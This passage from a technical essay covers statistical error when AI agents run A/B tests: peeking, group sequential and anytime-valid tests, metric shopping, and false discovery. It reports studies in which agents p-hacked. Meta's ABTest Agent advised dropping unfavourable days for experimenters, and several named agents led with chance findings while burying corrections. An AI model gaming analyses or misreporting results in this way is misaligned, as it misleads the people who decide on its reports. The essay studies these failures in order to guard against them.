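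Two separate experiments would have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive. Two looks at the same experiment have a smaller chance, because the later look includes the earlier data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the rates for equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level:

| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
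| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

About half of these false positives are apparent gains.

The last row follows from the behaviour of the z-score, the difference divided by its standard error. As users accumulate, the difference shrinks towards zero, but so does its standard error, so the z-score continues to vary as widely as it did on the first day. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, 99% of the data are new, and the z-score's correlation with its old value is only 0.1. Each hundredfold increase is therefore almost a fresh draw with a 5% chance of a false positive, and an experimenter with unlimited time gets unlimited draws. Even within 10,000 observations, an ordinary size for an online test, peeking can more than double the false positive rate, according to *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015).

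### How often people peek

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 experiments started in April 2014 by 916 customer accounts on Optimizely. At the time, Optimizely's dashboard showed a running "chance to beat the baseline", and customers could stop an experiment whenever they liked. The researchers had daily figures for each experiment, so they could see what the customer would have seen on the dashboard each day and whether the experiment ended that day.

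They compared days on which the displayed figure had just reached 90% with days on which it had just missed. Which side of 90% an experiment falls on is a matter of luck when it is that close, so a jump in stopping at 90% suggests that the figure itself caused people to stop. In the wider of the ranges where they found a jump, the odds of stopping rose by a factor of 5 to 8. The researchers estimated that 57% of the experimenters whose tests came near 90% were stopping because the figure had reached it. A revised version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (December 2018), gave an estimate of 73%.

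The finding depends on the choice of analysis. The first version tried 15 widths for the range around 90%, with straight and curved trend lines. Only 9 of the 29 resulting estimates showed a jump, even at the lenient 10% significance level. This is a concern in a study of p-hacking, although the researchers reported all 29 estimates.

Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their working paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation*, covers 2,482 experiments that 245 firms ran on another platform between 2014 and 2017. If firms stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, their final p-values should cluster just below that threshold. They compared the number of final p-values on either side of 0.05 with a smooth curve fitted to the whole set and found no excess below it. The published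 article uses 2,270 experiments, tests several thresholds and again finds essentially no p-hacking, even across more than 16,000 p-values for all the metrics on the dashboard.

To test what their method could detect, Miller and Hosanagar replayed their own experiments day by day and stopped a chosen share of them at the first p-value below 0.05. The method detected the manipulation about 20% of the time when they stopped a tenth of the experiments this way, 76% of the time for a fifth, and at least 95% of the time for three tenths or more. It should therefore have detected peeking on the scale that Berman and colleagues reported. But the replay assumes an experimenter who looks every day and stops at once. If people check once a week, or wait a few days to be sure, their final p-values are more scattered, and the method could miss many of these cases. Berman and colleagues' daily records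 are better suited to detecting the decision to stop, although this also works only if experimenters react sharply to a particular number.

The two groups of customers also differed. Optimizely had a free tier for part of the period, whereas every firm in Miller and Hosanagar's sample paid. Berman and colleagues measured whether visitors clicked anywhere on the page, which may not have been what the customer cared about. Miller and Hosanagar mostly analysed purchases, where a false winner costs money. Both studies are probably roughly right about their own customers, and how often people peek probably depends on who they are and how much they stand to lose from a mistake.

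Even on the higher estimates, peeking did only moderate damage at Optimizely. Among customers who peeked, it raised the share of significant results with no true effect from 33% to 42% (40% in the revision). A third of the significant results would have been false even without peeking, because about three quarters of the changes customers tested had no effect.

### An agent that can look every hour

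An agent can check results on a schedule, and as Daley and colleagues point out, each additional comparison takes almost no extra effort. If an agent checks the checkout test once a day for 14 days and stops at the first significant result, its false positive rate is about 22%. If it checks every hour, it makes 336 checks and the rate is between 37% and 53%. An instruction such as "end the test once the result is significant" is enough to cause this.

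Checking the results early does no harm by itself. An agent that reads them hourly but may call a winner only on day 14 still has a false positive rate of 5%, and the hourly readings let it catch a broken page quickly. The harm comes from letting the readings decide when the test ends, and it depends on what kind of result ends the test.

Stopping winners early raises the false positive rate, as the table shows, and also inflates the estimated lift. On day 4 the shop has about 28,600 users per group and a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, so a lead must be at least 0.49 points, a lift of almost 5%, to be significant. If the true lift is 1%, every win the agent declares on day 4 overstates it about fivefold or more.

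Stopping losers early does not by itself raise the false positive rate, but it inflates the results of the pages that survive. Suppose the agent drops any page that is behind at the halfway point and tests the rest once, at the planned end. A useless page then has slightly less than the usual 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, since a dropped page can't be declared a winner. But half of the useless pages survive because they were lucky in the first half of the test, and that luck stays in their final figures. On average, these survivors show a false lift of about 0.8%, which is as large as many real improvements. Nearly 5% of them end with a significant gain, so a reviewer who sees only the survivors faces nearly twice the usual false positive rate. The rule also discards about 30% of pages with a true lift of 1%.

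Extending inconclusive tests is the easiest of these habits to defend, because more data usually help. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, notes that researchers often see it as a legitimate way to gain power. It does increase power, but it also gives a page that makes no difference another chance to reach significance. If the shop doubles the length of every test that misses significance and then tests again at the 5% level, its false positive rate is 8%. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which up to four extensions raised the rate to 14.3%. Any system that lets its agents extend experiments, as AgentX does, needs a statistical test that accounts for extensions.

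YouTube's Online Agent does all of this when it ranks candidates each day. It stops testing candidates that fall out of the ranking and collects another day of data on those that stay. Wang and colleagues give no planned duration for these experiments and describe no correction for checking the results daily, so a candidate may well reach the engineers when its numbers happen to be good. The tuned reward settings are the most exposed to this risk, because the agent had no offline score for them and chose between them on live results alone. A new test of fixed length before launch would remove most of the concern, but Wang and colleagues do not mention one.

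### Group sequential tests

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before people ran experiments on websites. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, of which 33 were analysed before they ended and most had no stopping rule. His remedy was the group sequential test, in which researchers fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold than they would for a single look. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, they need a p-value below 1.58% at each of five looks, 1.06% at each of ten, or 0.75% at each of twenty.

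Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five analyses, tumours had shrunk enough to count as a response in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single planned analysis. It was not significant under the five-look rule, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

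O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and falls with each look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the z-score needed at each look as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. With five looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, compared with 2.41 at every look under Pocock's rule. Early flukes rarely exceed the high initial thresholds, and the last threshold is almost as easy to pass as that of an ordinary test.

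Both designs suit an agent that follows a fixed schedule, but they offer no protection if the agent adds a sixth look because the fifth was close to the threshold.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate however often one looks and whenever one stops. Johari and colleagues built such a test for Optimizely, which launched it in January 2015. They used the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which calculates at every look

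Λ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ)

Here f_θ(data) is the probability of the data if the true effect is θ, and f₀(data) is their probability if there is no effect. H is a set of weights, fixed in advance, for how plausible each effect is. Λ is the average, weighted by H, of how many times more probable the data are under each effect than under no effect. The test rejects the hypothesis of no effect as soon as Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false positive rate α of 5%.

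With many users and a bell-shaped H centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the integral becomes

Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ²d² / (2V(V + τ²)))

where d is the observed difference and V is its squared standard error.

Λ is an e-process. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains e-processes in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one euro and bets against the claim that the change has no effect, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. The gambler's money can't fall below zero, and large winnings are evidence against the claim. Under the formal definition in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 if the no-effect claim is true, whatever rule decides when to stop.

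Ville's inequality therefore limits false positives. If there is no effect, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose a gambler started a fair game with one euro and had a 6% chance of reaching 20 euros at some point. By planning to stop on reaching 20 euros, the gambler would expect to finish with at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.20 euros. A fair game allows no expected profit, so the chance can't exceed 5%. This holds for any number of looks, so looking every hour doesn't push the false positive rate above α.

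Extending an experiment can also be safe. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) states that an experimenter may multiply the old e-value by an e-value from fresh data, even if the old result prompted the extension, as long as the betting rule for the new data was fixed before anyone saw that data.

### The checkout test again

Suppose the shop sets τ at 0.3 percentage points, so that lifts of around 3% count as plausible. On day 4 the new page leads by 0.6 points. The ordinary p-value is 0.017, so a peeker would stop. V is 0.063, which makes Λ 3.4. This is far below the threshold of 20, so the test continues.

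On day 14 there are 100,000 users per group, and the lead has shrunk to the 0.3 points of the original example. The ordinary test, used once, gives p = 0.026. V is now 0.018 and Λ is 3.3, still below the 20 that the anytime-valid test requires. The anytime-valid 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.71 points, compared with 0.04 to 0.56 for the ordinary one. To declare a winner on day 14, the shop would need a lead of 0.41 points with the anytime-valid test, compared with 0.263 with the ordinary test. If the lead stayed at exactly 0.3 points, Λ would reach 20 on about day 26.

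The protection therefore reduces power. The table below compares the designs for a page with a true lift of 3.8%, which the ordinary test detects 80% of the time. The figures for the anytime-valid test are approximate and assume hourly looks.

| Test | Lead needed on day 14 | Power with 100,000 users per group | Users per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.26 points | 80% | 100,000 |
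| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 0.27 points | 79% | 103,000 |
| Pocock, five looks | 0.32 points | 70% | 123,000 |
| Mixture test, any number of looks | 0.41 points | 50% | 170,000 |

The last column gives the maximum the shop must be prepared to collect. With the mixture test, about half of the experiments on such a page would have ended by 100,000 users. When Johari and colleagues compared run lengths on more than 40,000 past experiments, their test sometimes finished sooner than a fixed-length test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect, but it could also need two or three times as many users. In practice, nobody knows the effect in advance, and when the planned effect was off by 30% to 50%, their test was typically much shorter than the fixed-length test.

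The threshold of 20 is strict enough to protect a test that could run forever, which is more protection than the shop may want. Over only 14 days, a useless page would reach it in about 1.4% of tests, not 5%. A shop that will never extend a test can therefore do better with a group sequential design. The mixture test is worth using when the agent decides the duration as it goes.

Anytime-valid tests also don't prevent exaggerated estimates of the effect. On day 4, a page needs a lead of about 0.86 percentage points to reach the threshold, so a true 3% lift that reaches it that day will look like a lift of almost 9%. The shop should report the interval or measure the effect again before it counts the gain.

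The mixture test can also be applied to the YouTube results. With a bell-shaped H and a 5% rate, an effect must lie at least 3.03 standard errors from zero to pass. Judging by the rounded intervals that Wang and colleagues published, all eight significant gains on the surfaces where the changes ran would meet that threshold. Of the six significant gains for YouTube as a whole, three would meet it and three would fall just short, including the one for the tuned reward settings. A gain that falls short may still be real. But if the daily looks influenced when those experiments ended, the evidence for those three is weaker than a 95% interval suggests.

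### Lindon's case for using these tests with agents

Michael Lindon of Netflix argued in *ERCIM News* in 2026 that autonomous experimentation needs anytime-valid methods. He starts with the canary test, in which a company releases new software to a small random group of devices and watches for problems. The company needs to check continuously because users suffer for as long as a bad release stays live. Lindon describes an agent that reads the code changes, guesses which one caused a problem, edits it and runs another canary test, repeating the process until the problem is gone.

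He argues that such an agent will peek at accumulating data, follow up borderline results and report only the outcomes that survive, simply because it is trying to find an answer. The methods were designed to address these same failures in humans. He also proposes controlling error across the whole series of experiments, which is a separate problem from deciding when to stop an experiment.

The argument is strong for stopping, because Ville's inequality holds for any stopping rule that uses only what has happened so far, even a language model's judgement that nobody can write down. The company doesn't need to know whether the agent stopped out of habit, bias or calculation. It only has to make sure that the platform, not the agent, fixes H before the test starts and calculates Λ.

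Besides relying on formal guarantees, a company can hide the results from the agent until a planned date, with a separate automatic check for harm. Pocock recommended some secrecy about interim results for a similar reason. Hiding them keeps the full power of the ordinary test but delays good changes. Lindon therefore overstates the case when he writes that formal guarantees are "the only protection available".

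The guarantee also assumes that the data going into Λ are complete. Daley and colleagues report that in some sessions, Meta's ABTest Agent went along with experimenters who wanted a positive result, recommending steps such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Because the inequality covers every day at once, an experimenter using an e-process can safely end the test on the best day, but deleting a bad day from the middle amounts to cancelling a bet after losing it and breaks the guarantee.

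An agent can achieve much the same by dropping a losing test and launching the same page again as a new experiment. Each launch resets the e-value to 1 and adds another 5% chance of a false positive, so five launches of a useless page can have up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The platform can prevent this by recognising the repeated treatment and multiplying the new e-value by the old one. At YouTube, a candidate that has dropped out of the ranking could in principle return, and if it did, its earlier results would have to count.

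The physics paper *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes a more basic limit, which is that anytime validity corrects for searching over time but not across hypotheses. The shop's 5% guarantee applies to one page and one metric that it chose before the test. If the agent runs a separate anytime-valid test on purchases, clicks, revenue and time on site, then presents whichever reaches 20 as the one that mattered, the risk of a false positive in its report can exceed 5%, even though each test's own guarantee still holds.

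## Metric shopping: choosing the measure or the analysis after seeing the data

Metric shopping means choosing the metric, user group, time window or analysis after seeing which one gives a favourable result. The agent chooses what to calculate from data it already has, whereas peeking affects when it stops collecting data. Running the checkout test for exactly 14 days, with nobody looking before the end, prevents peeking, but the agent can still shop for metrics on day 15.

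Scientists usually call this p-hacking, a term that also covers peeking. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who coined the term, recall in *False-Positive Citations* (2018) that they and many other psychologists had dropped outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance, and thought it about as serious as jaywalking. They changed their minds after the simulations in *False-positive psychology* (2011). According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), four such practices used together raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 60%.

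Looking at many metrics does no harm by itself. If an analyst notices that the new page did best among phone users, that finding is a good idea to test in the next experiment. Reporting it as the result of the current experiment is metric shopping. Daley and colleagues likewise say that teams may look at any data when debugging, but should base a launch on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment started. Online companies can follow this rule more easily than most scientists, because new users arrive every day and the company can retest a promising finding within weeks.

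### How quickly the choices multiply

An agent can shop among more than metrics. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists which data to include, how to code the variables and which test to run. In the checkout test, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Planned | Tempting alternative after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of visitors who buy | Clicks on the payment button |
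| User group | All visitors | New visitors on phones |
| Time window | All 14 days | The best seven |
| Exclusions | Known bots | Also the day on which the old page did best |
| Outlier rule | Count orders in full | Cap very large orders |
| Estimator (the formula for the effect) | Difference between averages | Difference adjusted for earlier purchases |

An analyst could defend nearly every entry in the last column. Just three options for each of the six choices give 729 ways to analyse one test. Some published systems, such as AgentX, let agents switch methods and time windows themselves.

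Suppose the new page has no effect and the agent tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level. Each metric has a 95% chance of showing no significant effect, so the chance that all 20 show none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If the agent reports only gains, the chance of a false positive is 2.5% for each metric and 40% overall.

Real metrics are usually correlated. A visitor who buys has also clicked and spent money, so a treatment group that happens to contain more keen buyers will look good on all three measures. Twenty correlated metrics therefore offer fewer than 20 independent chances of a fluke. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5, the 64% chance of at least one fluke falls to about 42%, and at a correlation of 0.9 it falls to about 15%.

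Correlation between metrics also makes the remaining flukes more convincing. When one of several correlated metrics crosses the significance threshold by chance, the others usually move in the same direction, and the agent can list them as confirmation.

Searching across user groups that do not overlap carries the highest risk of a false positive, because their results are almost independent. Splitting the test by ten countries gives a 40% chance of a false positive in at least one of them. Switching between estimators for the same metric adds much less risk, since they mostly agree.

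### Why counting the comparisons may not help

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 metrics and a 5% significance level, each metric would need a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the metrics are correlated, provided the experimenter fixed the list of metrics before seeing the data.

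Suppose the agent looks at the plain percentages for ten countries, sees that Norway has the largest lift relative to its noise, and tests only Norway. Even if the page has no effect, the agent has a 22% chance of finding a significant gain this way, because it would have tested whichever country came out ahead. The result needs a correction for multiple comparisons, even though the agent can truthfully report that it ran one test. The correction has to count every comparison the agent would have made if the data had been different, and an agent that explores freely has no list of those comparisons.

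The rule for success can also conceal a search. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, OpenAI's Codex sometimes declared support for a hypothesis if either of two coefficients was significant. It did so in 1 of 20 ordinary runs and in 5 of 20 runs where it was told to look for confirmation. Such a rule changes no thresholds or estimates, but it nearly doubles the chance of success if the two measures are unrelated.

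### Requests for a significant week at Meta

Metric shopping has already occurred at Meta, and the ABTest Agent's advice to remove unfavourable days was only one example. Daley and colleagues also quote experimenters' requests. One that sometimes worked was to ask whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period. A 14-day test contains eight such periods. If the change has no effect, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is just under 10%, compared with 2.5% for the planned comparison.

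Another experimenter already knew that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. This is more troubling than the earlier case of the logging fault on day 9, because the experimenter chose the exclusion for its effect and then wanted a justification. In the day 9 case, the agent found the fault before it knew how dropping the day would change the result.

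The ABTest Agent leaves all calculation to fixed code, so the figures in these sessions were presumably correct. This protects the company against invented numbers, but the choice of which numbers to compute can still be biased. Daley and colleagues report that a number of sessions involved p-hacking and that requests for it occasionally succeeded, but they do not say how many sessions there were.

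Like Fa and Culjak, they argue that the cost of an analyst's time used to limit the search. The arithmetic supports this. An analyst with time for five unrelated comparisons has a 12% chance of finding a significant gain from a useless change, so the search usually fails and the analyst gives up. With 100 comparisons, the chance is 92%. The old limit also prevented useful checks, but it kept most searches too short to find a false gain.

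### What agents report when nothing works

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how far agents will take such a search when there is no effect to find. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an invented programme to help people into work. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes in the data, which included employment, earnings, debt and health and were each measured after 6 and 12 months.

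The agent was told in its prompt that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agent was encouraged to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants, and asked to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The basic estimator was fixed, but the agent could choose the outcome, follow-up date, participants and control variables.

| Agent | Reports led by a significant result | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening said the finding failed a correction or could be chance |
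|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 35% | 54% |

The last three columns cover only the reports led by a significant result. The four agents led with a false positive 54% to 98% of the time. The prompt strongly encouraged this, and a Claude report that opens with a warning that its finding may be due to chance is closer to honest exploration than to metric shopping. But a company that copies only the headline estimate and p-value into a dashboard would lose the warning.

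Each analysis was valid on its own. When the researchers took the programs GPT-6-Luna had written and ran them on new data with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the expected 5%. Nearly all the false positives came from the choice of analysis. Testing 18 unrelated outcomes would give a 60% chance of at least one significant result, and Luna could also search within groups of participants, which explains how it found one almost 100% of the time.

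Since simulated data might have encouraged unusual behaviour, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published experiments: a workplace wellness programme, an information campaign for working mothers and a consumer survey. They reshuffled the real treatment assignments in two and made up a treatment in the third, so again the treatment could not have had an effect. Luna still led with a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

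These results matter for A/B tests because all the data came from randomised experiments, and randomisation does not limit which outcome or group of users an analyst can choose.

### Correcting a p-value by running the agent again

Rerunning an agent on subsamples of its data can reveal a biased search, as the immigration example showed earlier. Gunsilius and colleagues also use the reruns to correct the reported p-value:

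1. The agent finishes its analysis and saves the code, which gives a p-value, p.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of its size. A small subsample inherits little of the luck that attracted the agent to the analysis.
3. They run the saved code on each subsample and sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at or below p, and unfavourable ones, where it is above p.
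4. They give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no sign that this is a repeat.
5. Each copy describes the analysis it has chosen, and then compares it with the original. This gives the share of copies that choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples, a₁, and on unfavourable ones, a₀.

The corrected p-value is

p_corrected = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

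The formula follows from what a p-value means. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is at or below p with probability p. The probability that the agent gets a p-value that small and reports the analysis is therefore p·a₁, and the probability that it gets a larger one and reports the analysis is (1 − p)·a₀. The formula divides the first probability by the sum of the two, which gives the share of reports of this analysis that have a p-value of p or less. If the agent is equally likely to report the analysis in both cases, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value does not change.

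Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to one of the best-known datasets in economics. Card and Krueger had surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. GPT-6-Luna had to compare the changes in the two states and lead with the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the wage increase had added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.0252). Card and Krueger's main estimate was 2.30 (p = 0.055).

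Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The correction is

(0.0252 × 0.126) / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043

so selection had made the evidence look 1.7 times as strong as it was. The upper 95% bound on the corrected value was 0.052, which is no longer significant. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the estimate itself rose from 0.027 to 0.053.

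The corrected p-value for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the same as the original. In 97% of its runs, the model openly declined to lead with the most compelling result, though in one of those runs it mentioned having looked at about 30 results. It had led with false positives in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so a company can infer little from its restraint here about how it would behave on another task.

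In the immigration study, the prompt came from an invented researcher at a group that favours more open immigration. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. GPT-6-Luna tested six measures of support for welfare and led with support for the unemployed because that measure had "the clearest negative estimate", even though the result went against the group's interests. After correction, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 and the result remained significant.

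### What the correction assumes and costs

On the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On the real datasets with no treatment effect, it cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also reduces power. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance found the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test found it only 50% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. A company that can name its primary metric beforehand should therefore do so, and use the correction only for results it already has.

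The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The p-value would be valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agent favours good results on small subsamples about as strongly as on the full data.
- It chooses the reported analysis often enough for the repeats to find it again.
- The agent describes its analysis truthfully and recognises the same analysis in another run.
- The prompt does not depend on the data.
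- The units in the data are independent.

In an A/B test, the researchers could treat each user as a unit and keep all of a user's records together, but this fails if users influence each other. Assuming that an agent describes its methods truthfully is reasonable for biased search but a poor assumption for deliberate exploitation, since an agent that misleads people about its results might also mislead them about its methods.

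The requirement for a fixed prompt rules out the sessions at Meta. If an experimenter keeps asking for other weeks until one gives a significant result, part of the search is the experimenter's own thinking, which nobody can reset.

Repeating the agent also takes a lot of computing time. The simulations used up to 640 repeats for each reported result, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run the saved code. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no copy had chosen the original analysis again even after 640 repeats. The method treats the result as not significant in such cases.

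Letting agents correct their own p-values would take much less work, and many try. On the simulated trials, three of the four agents corrected nearly all their leading results for the number of tests they had run, and the fourth, Luna, corrected 58%. But none of them returned the corrected value as the headline p-value, and only 7% to 25% of the reports mentioned it in the opening.

The agents also based their corrections on lists of analyses they had compiled as they went. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and used a refinement of the Bonferroni method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. On subsamples of the same data, copies of the model counted from 6 to 194 tests and together chose 129 different analyses to report. The list of 26 was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee anything.

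### The m-value

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose another way to judge a selected result. They keep the data fixed and ask how unusual the result is among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For a reported result t, the m-value is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

If the shop's agent reports a 3% lift, and only 20 of 1,000 defensible analyses of the same test give a lift that large, m is 0.04.

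Finding the 1,000 analyses is the hard part. The researchers generate them with AI agents that start from different beliefs, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. To test whether immigration reduces support for welfare, they ran 20 agents with anti-immigration views, 20 with pro-immigration views and 20 with neither. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and logged them all. A different AI model then removed analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392. Most of their z-scores were between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative conclusion or a clearly positive one.

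The researchers then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams in this distribution. If the teams had chosen their analyses at random, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the teams' significant results it was 40%. Significant results naturally lie further out in the distribution, but only 17% of the agents' significant analyses fell below 0.05, which suggests that the human teams had selected theirs more strongly.

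| Number | What varies | What stays fixed | What a small value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | The data | The analysis | Without an effect, data this favourable would be rare for an analysis chosen in advance |
| Corrected p-value | The data, and the agent's choice along with them | The agent and its prompt | Without an effect, data this favourable would be rare even when the agent chooses this analysis |
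| m-value | The analysis | The data | Few analyses in the comparison set give such an extreme result |

A finding can be true with a small m-value or false with a large one. The unusual analysis may be the best one, for instance because it removes noise that the others leave in. And if chance puts too many keen buyers in the treatment group, nearly every analysis of the checkout test will show a gain, so a useless page will get a large m-value. The corrected p-value allows for bad luck in the assignment, but it does not measure whether the chosen analysis answers the right question.

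The two numbers can lead to very different conclusions, as they did for Luna's finding on immigration and welfare. Gunsilius and colleagues computed its m-value from 811 analyses by 60 Luna agents and got 0.23, which suggests nothing unusual. Yet repeated runs of the agent had shown that it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis on favourable data. All the agents in the comparison set had searched in similar ways, so a selected result looked typical among them.

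The m-value also depends on which agents are in the comparison set. Adding agents with extreme views would make extreme results look more normal without any change to the data. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value can be interpreted only alongside the procedure that produced it, and report that the human analyses ranked almost identically against a set built with another model. But their method of producing varied analyses, which was to assign beliefs to agents, may not work with later models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, Gunsilius and colleagues found again that agents tended to reach conclusions that suited their assigned beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, however, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief.

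The m-value costs less than the replay correction. The comparison set for the immigration question cost about $100, or $1.68 per run, and can be reused for every claim about that question. At the same price per run, 640 repeats for a single corrected p-value would cost about $1,100. A company could reasonably use m-values to decide which reports to question, and save the replay correction or a new experiment for important decisions.

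### When the agent redefines the metric

An agent that can write new metrics, as YouTube's Reward persona writes reward formulas, has far more to choose from than one limited to existing metrics. Suppose the shop tracks ten unrelated metrics and the new page affects none of them. An agent that reports the best one has a 22% chance of a significant gain. If it instead combines them into an "engagement score" after seeing the results, giving the most weight to whatever rose and none to whatever fell, the chance is about 55%. The score would look like a single metric, so a Bonferroni correction would treat it as one comparison and change nothing.

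There are still good reasons to change a metric. The outcomes a company cares about most, such as whether customers stay for years, are slow and noisy to measure, so it needs faster substitutes. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes how the social media company ShareChat chooses them. The company collected past A/B tests and labelled by hand those in which one version was clearly better, usually because its main long-term metric had improved. It also generated A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. A good substitute detects the known winners and seldom shows a difference in the A/A tests.

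With the right set of metrics, ShareChat could cut missed effects by 35%, or reach the same power with 3.5 times fewer users. With the same reduction, the shop would need about 410,000 users per group to detect a 1% lift, instead of 1.44 million.

An agent could do this work well, and it would not be metric shopping, because the agent would have to validate the metric on other experiments before using it to decide a new one. But an agent that tries thousands of formulas on a few dozen past tests will find some that fit by luck, so the company should hold back some past tests for a final check. The labels used to judge every substitute also come from the long-term metric. If the agent could change that metric as well, there would be no independent standard for judging its new ones.

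Sometimes a metric turns out to be broken while a test is running. Daley and colleagues describe how Meta's agent took ten minutes to find that a metric was counting some events twice on days when experiment versions changed. That metric clearly needed correcting. A company can correct such a fault after seeing the results if it applies the new definition to both groups and all affected days, and publishes the old figure beside the new one. If the launch decision depends on which definition is used, the company should rerun the test with the corrected metric as the primary one.

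## False discoveries across a long series of experiments

The shop's agent can avoid peeking and metric shopping by fixing one metric and one duration for every test, waiting until the end and reporting each result as planned. Over hundreds of tests, many of the winners it declares will still be useless, because most ideas fail and each failed idea has a small chance of looking like a success.

### How many declared winners are false

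Say the agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and each test has 80% power. It will find about 80 of the 100. The other 900 ideas do nothing, but 2.5% of them, 22 or 23, will show a significant gain by chance. About 22% of the declared winners are therefore false. This share is the false positive risk, and its general formula is

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

Here π is the share of ideas that do nothing, α is the chance that a useless change shows a significant gain (2.5% in this example), and 1 − β is the power. If the power is only 20%, the agent finds 20 of the working ideas and as many false ones as before, so the risk rises to 53%.

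In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates and worked out the risk that each implies:

| Company | Ideas that work | Risk at 20% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 41.5% | 22.1% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 52.9% | 31.0% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 59.0% | 36.5% | 26.4% |

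The success rates are rough, because companies count successes differently and nobody knows how many of the successes were real. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* gives a separate but similar estimate. Across 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, it finds that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false, mainly because about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero.

Very low power makes even a small p-value unconvincing. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, a lift of 337% with p = 0.009. A test of that size has about 3% power to detect a 10% lift. Even at Microsoft's success rate, the false positive risk would be 63%.

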